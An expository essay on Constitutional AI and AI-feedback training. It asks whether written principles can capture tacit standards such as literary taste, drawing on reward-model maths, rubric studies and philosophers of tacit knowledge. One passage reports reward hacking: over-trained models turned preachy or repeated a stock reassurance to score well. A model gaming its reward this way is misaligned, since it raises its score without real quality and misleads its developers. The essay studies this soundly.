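# When Written Principles Cannot Guide AI Feedback: Recognising Tasks That Depend on Tacit Judgement

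## How written principles become training feedback

Constitutional AI trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, with feedback from another AI model in place of some or all human feedback. This second model, the critic, compares outputs against a set of written principles called the constitution. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced the method in 2022 to make an AI assistant less harmful, and other developers have since used related methods on medical and scientific questions. Constitutional AI needs far fewer human judgements than training on human feedback alone, and outsiders can read the constitution and argue with it.

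The method also depends on the critic being able to tell from the principles which output is better, and for some tasks this may not be possible. Experienced editors can agree that one story is better told than another, and researchers that one paper matters more than another, but their standards are tacit, meaning that none of them could write down all of their criteria. Anyone who wants to train a model on such a task must first find out how much of the standard can be written into a constitution. The easiest way to see where a constitution can fail is to follow the method from the first prompt to the trained model.

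### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and record which they prefer. Developers train a reward model on many of these comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the kind of output people chose. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards outputs that score well. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that RLHF usually uses tens of thousands of human labels, and objected that nobody can work out what the training aims at by reading that many. For harmlessness, they replaced the labels with two sets of sixteen short principles, one set for each stage of their procedure. They say they chose these principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

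The first stage begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost any request. The researchers gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model gave fabricated advice to use an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then added a written request to identify ways the answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replied that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second request asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer refused to help the user for the same reasons.

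Bai and colleagues ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful. When they read through samples, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that the first revision usually removed most of the harm anyway. With large models, skipping the critique made hardly any difference to the harmlessness scores. So even when a written reason looks sensible, that is weak evidence that it produced the result.

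### From two outputs to a label

In the second stage the fine-tuned model writes two outputs for the same harmful prompt. The critic receives the conversation, one principle, and the two outputs as options A and B, and the text breaks off just where the answer should come. The researchers do not need the critic to write anything. They read off the log probability it assigns to each option, a for A and b for B, and normalise the pair so that the two probabilities add up to one:

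p(B) = exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Of the two wifi answers, A recommends VeryEasyHack and B refuses. Under one of the sixteen principles, the critic must choose the less harmful response, considering whether each one encourages "illegal, unethical or immoral activity". If the log probabilities are −2.5 for A and −0.4 for B (invented but plausible figures), then p(B) is about 0.89, which becomes the label. The principle is enough to decide this case because it mentions illegal activity, and A gives instructions for some while B advises against it. A person with no views about wifi could apply the principle and make the same choice.

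Next comes the reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. In the usual way of fitting it, the difference between two scores, d = score(B) − score(A), goes through the logistic function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) to give a predicted probability that B is better, and the training minimises the cross-entropy between that prediction and the label p:

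loss = −[p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))]

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p. A label of 0.89 therefore pushes the refusal's score towards being about 2.1 higher than the other output's, while a label of 0.5 pushes the two scores towards being equal. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whichever features of the outputs correlate with high labels, and these may not be the features the principles mention.

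The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model, as in RLHF. The critic takes no part in this step, so its choices affect the language model only through the compressed version that the reward model has learned.

Bai and colleagues drew a fresh principle for each comparison and found the reward model more robust than when one principle supplied all the labels. Graded labels also worked much better than labels of plain 0 or 1. When the critic reasoned step by step before choosing, its written reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to the range from 40 to 60 per cent. This problem matters for tasks that depend on taste, because a critic that reasons before choosing can produce a confident label whether or not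 the principle favoured either output.

### The same procedure with two story openings

Now suppose the prompt is for the opening of a short story in which a woman returns to her late father's house. Output A begins: "The key still stuck. Marta put her shoulder to the door, the way he had shown her when she was nine, and went in without switching on the lights." Output B begins: "Someone had already taken in the bins. Marta stood at the gate looking at the clean square of pavement and tried to remember which day they went out." Under the principle, the critic must choose the opening that is more vivid, original and emotionally engaging.

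Both openings are competent and concrete, and both keep the grief slightly out of view. A fiction editor might firmly prefer one, and several editors might agree, but the principle fits both. Lengthening it doesn't obviously help. "Prefer restraint to stated emotion" also fits both, and "prefer details that imply a history" favours A only if the bins don't count as such a detail, which is the sort of thing the editors would be deciding in the first place.

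The critic must still give two probabilities. If they are near 0.5, the reward model learns only that the openings are about equal. If the critic gives B 0.8, something besides the principle influenced it. That influence could be good, since a model trained on a great deal of fiction and criticism may have picked up something close to the editors' taste, but it could also be the length of the outputs or the order in which they appeared. The reward model fits the 0.8 label whatever the cause.

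In their appendix, Bai and colleagues include worked comparisons to show the critic how to reason. One compares two outlines for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire. In the sample reasoning, they call the outlines "roughly comparable in quality", note that neither is harmful or dishonest, and pick the one that follows the user's instruction to number the sections. The choice is defensible. Because the researchers wrote the example themselves, it isn't evidence of what a critic does unprompted, but it shows how a comparison gets settled by the most easily checked difference when the principles don't favour either option. That may be harmless for an essay outline. In a short story, that difference could be almost anything, and a model trained on enough such labels would learn to produce it.

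The original experiments did not test this. Bai and colleagues used the critic to produce harmlessness labels, one for each of 182,831 prompts, and people to produce helpfulness labels for 135,296 comparisons. Crowdworkers who chatted with the resulting models judged them less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback for both. The researchers expected that helpfulness could also be trained without human labels, and that the same method could change a model's writing style or tone, but they left both for future work. Their results therefore support using constitutions for harmlessness, where many comparisons resemble the wifi case, but provide little evidence about using them for prose.

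Even some of their harmlessness principles were not criteria in the ordinary sense. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Another refers to Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi. Principles like these rely on a concept the critic already has, without spelling it out. Someone could try the same with fiction by telling the critic to choose the opening that a good editor would choose. Whether this works depends almost entirely on the critic, and the only way to find out is to compare its choices with those of real editors.

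### AI feedback in general

Constitutional AI is one form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI critic provides the preference labels used in training. The critic's instructions can be as simple as asking which output is better. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as using an AI proxy for the probability that a person would prefer one output to another. This raises the questions of how closely the proxy matches human judgement and how its bias affects what the trained model learns.

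Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the early comparison of AI with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. They trained one set of models on human labels and another on labels from an off-the-shelf critic, and had people rate the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the AI-feedback model to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71 per cent of the time, and the human-feedback model 73 per cent. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people rated the two kinds of model equally when comparing them directly. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88 per cent of responses rated harmless, against 76 per cent for human feedback.

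They also measured how often the critic's choice matched the human one, and found that the instructions had little effect. When asked only which output was better, the critic agreed with people on 76.1 per cent of summary pairs; with detailed instructions like those for human raters, it agreed on 77.4 per cent. Detailed instructions lowered agreement by 0.2 points for helpfulness and raised it by 0.7 for harmlessness. Nearly all of the critic's agreement with people therefore came from what it had learned before it was given any instructions. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants good labels, but it makes it harder to tell whether a constitution works, because a critic can score almost as well without one.

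The best prompt reached 78 per cent on summaries, which Lee and colleagues compared with an estimate that human raters agree with one another 73 to 77 per cent of the time on the same dataset. The comparison probably favours the critic, since they tested it only on summary pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence. The critic also tended to favour an option because of its position, especially in smaller models. To reduce this bias, they ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the two results. This precaution is worth copying. For the two openings about Marta, it would turn a preference based wholly on order into a label near 0.5, but it would not correct a preference for length.

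### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted and written for one prompt, that a critic scores one by one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents rubric-based rewards as a later growth of AI feedback, one that extends reinforcement learning to fields where no program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a clear version. For each prompt a strong language model, with a reference answer to hand, writes between 7 and 20 criteria and marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A critic then decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

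reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where cⱼ is 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 if not

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, pitfalls 0.9 and optional ones 0.3. An output that meets an essential and an optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A second version, in which the critic reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, did best.

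The gains in medicine were large. On a sample of 1,000 health conversations, a model trained on a critic's unaided marks scored 23.9 per cent. Giving the critic a reference answer raised the score to 31.7. Training with rubrics raised it to 32.0 when the rubrics were written without the reference answer, and to 35.9 when they were written with it. Explicit criteria therefore helped, and so did access to a good answer, from which the rubric writer could copy the facts that mattered. The benchmark is graded with rubrics written by physicians, which may favour models trained with similar rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues also found a smaller gain on multiple-choice science questions, which are graded without rubrics.

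Researchers have studied rubrics more closely than constitutions in the last two years or so, and much of what they have found applies to constitutions too, because both methods give a critic a written standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, counts Constitutional AI among the early efforts that made tacit notions of quality explicit. If people cannot capture the difference between two good stories in criteria written for that prompt, with both stories in view, a general document written in advance will probably not capture it either.

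Neither failure nor success with rubrics necessarily carries over to constitutions. A rubric breaks quality into separate items, and the definition used by Chen and colleagues requires criteria that are explicit, structured, divisible into independent units, and checkable one at a time. A constitution can include principles that call for an overall choice, such as the one about the wise and friendly person, so it might still capture a quality that is lost when divided into items. Success with rubrics may not transfer because a rubric can include criteria that matter for only one prompt. When Gunjal and colleagues used a fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt, such as that the response is concise and contains correct information, the model did worse than with rubrics written for each prompt. (The generic list also gave every item equal weight, so the comparison changed more than one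 thing.) In *Claude's Constitution*, a post of May 2023, Anthropic had reported nearly the reverse for harmlessness: one broad principle worked remarkably well, and much longer and more specific ones tended to generalise worse. A likely explanation is that harmful answers resemble one another across prompts much more than good medical answers do. Good stories are presumably closer to good medical answers in this respect.

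### A constitution that gives reasons

The 2023 constitution was still a list of standalone principles, and the model drew one at each step. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic made the change because, to use good judgement in new situations, a model needs to understand the purpose of what it has learned. Claude models also use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so a model can still use a constitution of this kind to judge responses.

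*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude to an experienced professional whom others trust to use judgement instead of a checklist. It says Claude should attend to "background desiderata", among other things. These are implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked. A programmer, for example, probably doesn't want the code to switch to another language halfway, and wouldn't think to say so. This suggests that part of what people want never gets written down. Reasons should help a critic with cases that a bare rule doesn't cover, because it can consider what the rule was for. It is less clear that they help with Marta, because the purpose of a good opening is hardly in dispute and an editor's skill lies in recognising which sentence achieves it. Anthropic presents the change as a considered belief about training and reports no experiment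 comparing the two kinds of document.

### Four conditions

Four conditions must hold for a constitution to produce useful feedback on a task. Later sections test them in this order, because if one condition fails, the results of the next test are hard to interpret.

1. Judges share a standard. Competent people who compare the same two outputs have to reach the same verdict clearly more often than chance. If editors split evenly over the two openings, there is no correct label for a critic to find, and the trouble lies with the task and not with the constitution.

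2. The standard can be stated. The practical meaning of this is narrow: someone can write it down well enough that a given critic, reading the statement, reaches the judges' verdicts. A text may pass with one critic and fail with another. Lawyers know the general difficulty well, and Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, asks whether natural language can specify in advance how to decide a truly new case at all. In law the meaning of a rule becomes clear partly through the cases that courts decide under it, and a constitution made only of principles has no such record behind it.

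3. The critic applies the statement. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, a critic that decides whether a principle fits an output draws on its pretraining data for what the words mean. Its sense of "vivid" may differ from an editor's. Ability matters too: the agreement with human raters that Lee and colleagues measured on summaries fell from 78.0 per cent with their largest critic to 62.7 with their smallest. Curiously, the smallest critic's labels still trained a model that people preferred to the baseline 68 per cent of the time. Random errors can cancel out over thousands of pairs, so the errors to look for are those that lean consistently one way.

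4. The statement still picks good outputs once a model has trained against it. Agreement on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee this, because training searches for whatever scores well, and the search can end in reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality stalls or falls. It happened even with harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became overly harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Nothing in that sentence is harmful, and a critic looking for the less harmful response has no reason to mark it down. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. They could do so because they were able to name what was wrong.

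## Why some standards resist being written down

Anyone considering a constitution for a task like story writing can first ask why nobody has already written down the standard, before recruiting judges or running a critic. Perhaps nobody has tried. A full statement may be too long or too dependent on context to be useful. The skill may be perceptual or physical. Or the standard may belong to a group of people who keep changing it. Written principles have good prospects in the first case and poor ones in the last. Whatever the reason, experts tend to say they know good work when they see it, so their account does not show which reason applies.

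The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made this kind of knowledge famous, observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a cyclist keeps his balance without being able to tell how, and may go on cycling with an entirely wrong theory of it. A later book of his opens with the slogan that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether this means only that people can't tell everything at one time, or that nobody could ever tell it. For skills, at least, Polanyi seems to have meant something closer to the first. He grants that a motion study can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but replies that the person could already perform them without being able to say what they were. So an expert's inability to state a standard today doesn't settle whether someone could write it down for a critic.

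The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge has simply gone unsaid, somatic knowledge depends on the body, and collective knowledge depends on living in a society. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins suggests that nobody had separated the three before because they feel the same to the person acquiring them and mostly occur together. Because experts may not be able to tell the kinds apart, the check can't rely only on what they say about their own skill.

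### When nobody has tried

Relational knowledge stays tacit for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what the other person needs to hear. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which American laboratories already had working. Thornton recounts that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had learned something crucial from personal contact. Early builders, for example, got the length of a wire at the top of the device right by copying existing designs, without knowing that the length mattered.

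Thornton objects that this is a strange example of tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the wire. The objection looks right. A pupil can copy a feature from good examples even when neither the pupil nor the teacher has noticed it. So interviewing the builders about their criteria would not have revealed the wire, but comparing lasers that worked with lasers that didn't might have.

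Chick sexing is the best-known case in which experts seemed unable to explain their judgements but a short explanation turned out to exist. Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within a day or so, to avoid spending money on feeding males that will never lay. Professionals tell them apart by looking for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say they often have no idea how they decide. The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a published figure of the bumps, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference.

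Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that showed the chick's sex. Once they knew where to look, they could see that a bump there was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They put this on a single instruction sheet with a few drawings, which took about a minute to read.

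They then showed 18 photographs of chicks, half male and half female, to 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick. The novices averaged 60.5 per cent correct, a little better than guessing. Those who then read the sheet scored 84 per cent on a second attempt, while the 16 who repeated the test without it fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same photographs. The instructed novices' mistakes also became more like the professionals', with the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the photographs rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

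People sometimes overstate this result as turning novices into experts in a minute. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can vary the pressure on the bump to bring out its shape. The professionals estimated their best accuracy on live birds at 99.4 per cent on average. They estimated that they had reached 95 per cent in about two and a half months and then needed years to reach their best, mostly because they were learning the rare types. Those last few points could decide whether a sexer made money. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 95 per cent of the time would have lost 80 cents on every hundred chicks. A short rule covered the common cases, and the rest probably took long experience with particular types.

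Still, the experiment refutes the step from "the practitioners can't say" to "nobody can". Some sexers did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned on live birds, with an expert checking their answers. Much of the skill was relational knowledge that looked perceptual, and an outsider working with an expert found it. The same approach is open to anyone with a pile of stories: ask the editor to mark the sentence that decided the matter, then look for what the marked sentences share. (Language models can now do some of that looking.)

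The chick-sexing case proves less about taste, because a chick's sex can be checked independently. When sexers disagreed, they cut the bird open. Anyone with normal eyesight can also see that a bump is round once somebody points to it. There is no such independent check on which story is better told, and when an editor points to the deciding sentence, a colleague may still see nothing special in it.

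### When the statement would be too long

Some standards have no tidy definition, yet people clearly apply them for reasons. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) gives "intelligent" as an example. No fixed set of features makes someone intelligent, but each relevant feature counts in only one direction. Being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and with enough such features nobody could sensibly deny that the word applies. Sibley compares this with a legal idea from H. L. A. Hart. Offer and acceptance count towards a valid contract, while fraud, duress and an open-ended list of other things can defeat it. People learn to apply such concepts more from cases than from rules, but they can explain what decided each case and use that to argue about the next.

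A constitution can include standards of this kind, especially if it contains worked cases. Experts often doubt this because they believe each decision involves too many considerations for any document to specify how to weigh them. Research on prediction in psychology suggests that the weighing matters less than they think.

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people's predictions with those of a statistical formula. In nearly all of them the formula did as well or better. Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians thought this required reading the whole pattern of scores. They averaged 62 per cent correct, while a formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others got 70 per cent, which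 none of the clinicians reached. In 1970 Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each clinician's own judgements. Most of these formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, presumably because a formula applies the same weights every time. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), found that formulas with equal weights generally beat the experts, and that even random weights did at least as well as the experts on average, provided that each weight had the right sign.

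If the same holds for a rubric, which criteria it includes and whether each counts for or against a response matter far more than whether an important criterion has a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. The difficulty of weighing many criteria would then be a poor reason to give up on written principles.

The formulas, though, worked from scores that somebody had already assigned to each patient, and a critic reading fiction has no such scores. Dawes thought that experts were still needed to decide what to look for, but that they were weak at combining what they found. A formula for stories might give vividness a weight of 0.3, but somebody or something would still have to rate the vividness, and that rating would involve the tacit part of the judgement.

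Experts may be unable to state a formula that was fitted to their choices. Goldberg's clinicians, for example, could not have dictated their weights; a statistician had to recover them from the judgements. This may not matter to someone writing a constitution, because a critic can apply a five-term sum whoever wrote it. It matters more with a reward model, which is also a formula fitted to choices but can have billions of parameters. If a reward model predicts editors' preferences well, those preferences follow a pattern, but people may still be unable to put that pattern into words.

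These formulas work because raising any one score mostly moves the result in the same direction. Sibley holds that features don't behave this way in matters of taste.

### When the skill is in perceiving

Sibley calls a word an aesthetic term if applying it takes taste, as with "vivid", "delicate", "moving" and "trite". Non-aesthetic features are those that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can pick out, such as pale colours or the number of characters in a novel. He accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. A vase is delicate because of its colouring and its curve, and it makes sense to ask which features are responsible. But he holds that no set of non-aesthetic features, however large, guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

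Sibley points out that pale colour, slimness and the lack of sharp contrast go with delicacy, but equally well with being insipid or washed out. Even after reading a full description of a vase in those words, we would have to look at it to know which of these it is. The same feature can also improve one work and harm another. Regular metre gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil the next. Sibley insists that the difficulty isn't complexity or a poor vocabulary. Even with a name or a sample for every shade and curve, he thinks, nobody could state the conditions for a quality like delicacy, because it depends on one particular combination of features and a slight change might destroy it.

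He makes one exception, which is that features can rule an aesthetic term out. A picture painted entirely in pale pastels, for example, can't be garish. So even where nobody can write down what makes a story good, people drafting principles may be able to write down some features that a good story of a given kind never has. A constitution made of such exclusions would remove the worst outputs but wouldn't help rank the rest.

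How far the argument undermines AI feedback depends on how strict the feedback needs to be. Sibley wanted features that put the verdict beyond question, whereas a training label only has to be right often enough. He even describes something like a critic working from principles, a man with no taste who observes carefully, works out generalisations, and "might frequently say the right things" about what is delicate. Sibley objects that this man is only guessing at what others can see, and that a small change in the object could make his guesses wrong without warning. A developer may not mind that a critic is guessing, but should care about where the guesses go wrong. On Sibley's account, they go wrong when the critic has to choose between outputs that share all the usual features, such as two competent openings about Marta.

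The argument concerns only the step from non-aesthetic features to aesthetic terms, so it doesn't rule out a principle written in aesthetic terms, such as one that favours the more vivid opening. But such a principle, like the one about the wise and friendly person, leaves the judgement to the critic. A later article, *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, goes further and denies any rational basis for comparing even two very similar works, because their qualities are incommensurable. If that is right, no principle could justify a choice between the two openings. Editors might still agree on one, and their agreement is what matters for training.

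Polanyi's explanation of why people who perceive well explain badly is that they rely on details without focusing on them, as when we recognise a face by attending to the whole. If we shift our attention to the features, they no longer help us recognise the face, much as the word "table" loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times and listens to the sound. British police kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but this was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. Similarly, an editor who has to list her criteria will name some things she relies on, miss others, and perhaps include a few she doesn't use. Polanyi still saw value in such analysis, since taking a whole apart deepens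 our understanding if we then put it back together.

Whether written rules for a bodily skill are usable may depend on who has to follow them. Polanyi elsewhere gave a formula for staying on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human can ride by following it. Collins points out that a robot with fast enough reactions might, and concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it seemed. Thornton replies that what a robot can do has no bearing on what the cyclist knows. That is hard to dispute as a point about knowledge, but Collins's question of whether a machine could follow the rule is more useful for writing a constitution, because its reader will be a machine. An AI critic might work quite well with a list of two hundred checks that would overwhelm a human editor.

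### When the standard belongs to a group

Making a document longer doesn't always make a standard more precise. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any action can be made to fit a rule on some interpretation. Masaryk University's *Ludwig Wittgenstein Investigations*, a set of course notes, illustrates the difficulty with the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. A pupil may see at once that these are the squares, but knowing how to square a number also takes a rule, and applying that rule takes another. Explanations must eventually end in a shared practice, where people trained in the same way simply go on in the same way.

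Every rule needs interpreting, so that need alone doesn't make stories a special case. "Choose the response that doesn't encourage illegal activity" works because nearly everyone, along with any model trained on what they write, counts breaking into a neighbour's wifi as illegal. "Prefer details that imply a history" relies on the practice of a much smaller group, and any further principles explaining which details count would rely on that practice too.

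Collins and Kusch (1998), in *The Shape of Actions*, separate actions that people try to perform in the same way each time, such as a golf swing, from "polimorphic" actions, which others expect to vary with the social setting, such as writing a love letter. A love letter copied from last year's successful one would miss the point, even if every sentence in it was good. Telling jokes is similar, according to the Times Higher Education review of the book, *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (2000), because no rule determines when a joke is appropriate, and one can be exactly right at a funeral. Knowing when to tell a joke is different from judging which of two written jokes is funnier, which seems to be one of the easier kinds of taste to put into words, as Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*.

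Collins, De Vries and Bijker (1997) argue in *Ways of going on* that people can master polimorphic actions only through socialisation, that is, by growing into the group that performs them. In a passage from his 2010 book, quoted on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Collins argues that copying the visible behaviour rarely reproduces the action, because the right behaviour changes with the context. This applies to preference pairs as well as principles, because pairs collected from one magazine in one year record what its editors wanted then.

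Collins thinks collective knowledge is the only kind that nobody can make explicit, though he adds "as far as we can foresee". He formed this view before language models had been trained on most of what literate communities publish. It is an open question whether that training amounts to socialisation, and a model's agreement with living judges is better evidence than any definition. But a model's training data and a constitution both stop at a certain date, while editors keep changing their minds about what is stale.

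Not everyone accepts that groups know things. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand and interpret one another can explain the same facts without a separate, collective kind of knowledge. The dispute makes little difference to a constitution, because on either view people acquire the standard by dealing with one another, and a written document can fall behind that standard.

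Some evidence suggests that the size of the group matters. Spangher and colleagues compared 42 prediction tasks in fields from mathematics to fiction, and measured how much better a trained model could predict people's preferences than written criteria could. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46. They call this consistent with collective tacit knowledge but do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself. The tasks with the most judges were often votes by readers, which may differ from editors' decisions in other ways too.

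A single task can fall under several of these explanations at once. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking, but deciding how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on what the customers' society will tolerate. For fiction, it would help to split the task before doing the check, because standards for continuity errors and clichés are probably easier to write down than a standard for whether an ending feels earned.

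### Signs that a task needs the full tests

Thinking through a task can show whether the risk of a tacit standard is high enough to justify paying judges and holding back test data before anyone trains a model, though it can't confirm that the standard is tacit. Four signs suggest the risk is that high, but each can mislead.

- Experts teach by example. Polanyi notes that medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks and can't use them until they have practised at the bedside, and that a taxonomist needs years of work with specimens. But the chick sexers also taught by example, when a sheet of paper would have saved their pupils some trouble. Teaching by example may be no more than a habit of the trade.

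- Reasons come after the verdict and persuade only people who are looking at the work. Sibley lists what reviewers of art actually do: they point at a line, name the quality they want others to notice, compare the picture with a Rembrandt, try a metaphor, repeat themselves and wave their arms. These are ways of getting someone to see, and they prove nothing to a person who hasn't looked. Late reasons aren't conclusive, however. Goldberg's clinicians believed that they were reading patterns, and a short sum did better.

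- Experts break their own stated rules and the work is better for it. An editor may tell every new writer to cut the adverbs and then buy a story full of them. The next step is to collect the exceptions and ask what they have in common. If she can say, the rule was merely incomplete, as the rules about contracts are, and she can add the exception to the constitution. If three editors give three answers, adding exceptions won't help much.

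- The same feature earns praise in one piece and blame in another. This is the easiest sign to look for, because old readers' reports and peer reviews are full of it. Take twenty of them, list the features they mention, and mark whether each counted for or against the work. If "spare prose" is a virtue in nine reports and a fault in eight, a principle in favour of spare prose will mislabel a good many pairs, and so will a principle against it.

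## Checking that competent judges agree

If readers praise spare prose in their reports about as often as they criticise it, they may share a standard under which spareness suits some stories and spoils others, or they may have different tastes. Only in the first case is there a shared standard for a constitution to describe. Switching to a reward model doesn't help in the second case, because a model trained on the choices of people with opposed tastes will score outputs about equally or reflect the taste of whichever group supplied more of the preference pairs.

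*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to the second case. Jia and colleagues took 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and kept only creative and everyday requests. Users had picked a winner 78.8 per cent of the time, but two annotators found both answers acceptable in over 92 per cent of a sample of 50 pairs. Jia and colleagues then had a language model suggest reasons for preferring each answer. The reasons for the winners looked just like the reasons for the losers, because some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

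They concluded that people have no unified preference on such requests, and built reward models that take each user's own criteria as an input. The conclusion is a little too strong, because ordinary reward models still predicted 60 to 69 per cent of the votes without being given any criteria. But when competent judges disagree, it is reasonable to personalise the reward model in this way or to leave the choice to a person. Checking whether they agree requires a panel of judges, a set of pairs to compare and a simple calculation.

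### Collecting the choices

The developer first has to decide whose judgement counts, which statistics can't settle. For a literary magazine it may be the editors', and for an app that writes bedtime stories it may be parents'. Psychologists who study creativity, including Teresa Amabile, have since the late 1970s used the consensual assessment technique, in which people who know a field rate work independently and without being given criteria. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, recommend judges at least as expert as whoever made the work. However, judges who are far more expert than the maker can miss differences between works. In one study they describe, college students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity among the students' own three artworks, but three professional artists didn't.

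At least three judges should then see each pair and choose one output, without conferring and without knowing who or what wrote either. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) provide a good model in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They randomised the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left, and writers who also served as judges never saw their own excerpts. Even seemingly harmless information about the author can affect judgements. Hennessey and colleagues report that judges who were told an artist's age rated collages as more creative than judges who weren't, whether or not the age was correct.

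The judges shouldn't receive training or a list of criteria at this stage, because their agreement would then partly reflect that guidance. The pairs should be about as close in quality as those the critic will compare. Almost anyone can tell a good story from a page of gibberish, so pairs like that would inflate the agreement.

### Agreement, kappa and the ceiling

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges choose the same output. With three judges, a pair of outputs counts as full agreement if all three make the same choice, and as one third if they split two to one, because only one of the three pairings of judges agrees. If they are unanimous on 52 pairs out of 100, raw agreement is (52 + 48/3)/100, or 68 per cent. Three judges who guessed would be unanimous on about 25 of the 100 pairs, which gives a raw agreement of 50 per cent. The margin of error on a figure like 68 per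 cent is about seven points either way with 100 pairs and about three with 400.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the raw agreement, and E is the agreement expected if two judges chose independently but each kept their usual rate of picking each option. The formula covers two judges, so with three the developer averages kappa over the three pairs. If the options are placed at random and no judge favours one side, E is 0.5, and 68 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.36.

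Kappa is more informative when the options have fixed identities. Suppose every pair contains one story by a professional and one by a beginner, and each judge picks the professional's 80 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a raw agreement of 68 per cent gives a kappa of zero. The judges agree that professionals generally write better, but they agree no more often than chance about which pairs are exceptions.

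Raw agreement also limits how well any critic can appear to do. Suppose that each pair has a shared verdict, and that each judge independently reaches it with probability p. Two judges agree when both reach it or both miss it:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the answer above one half, gives:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

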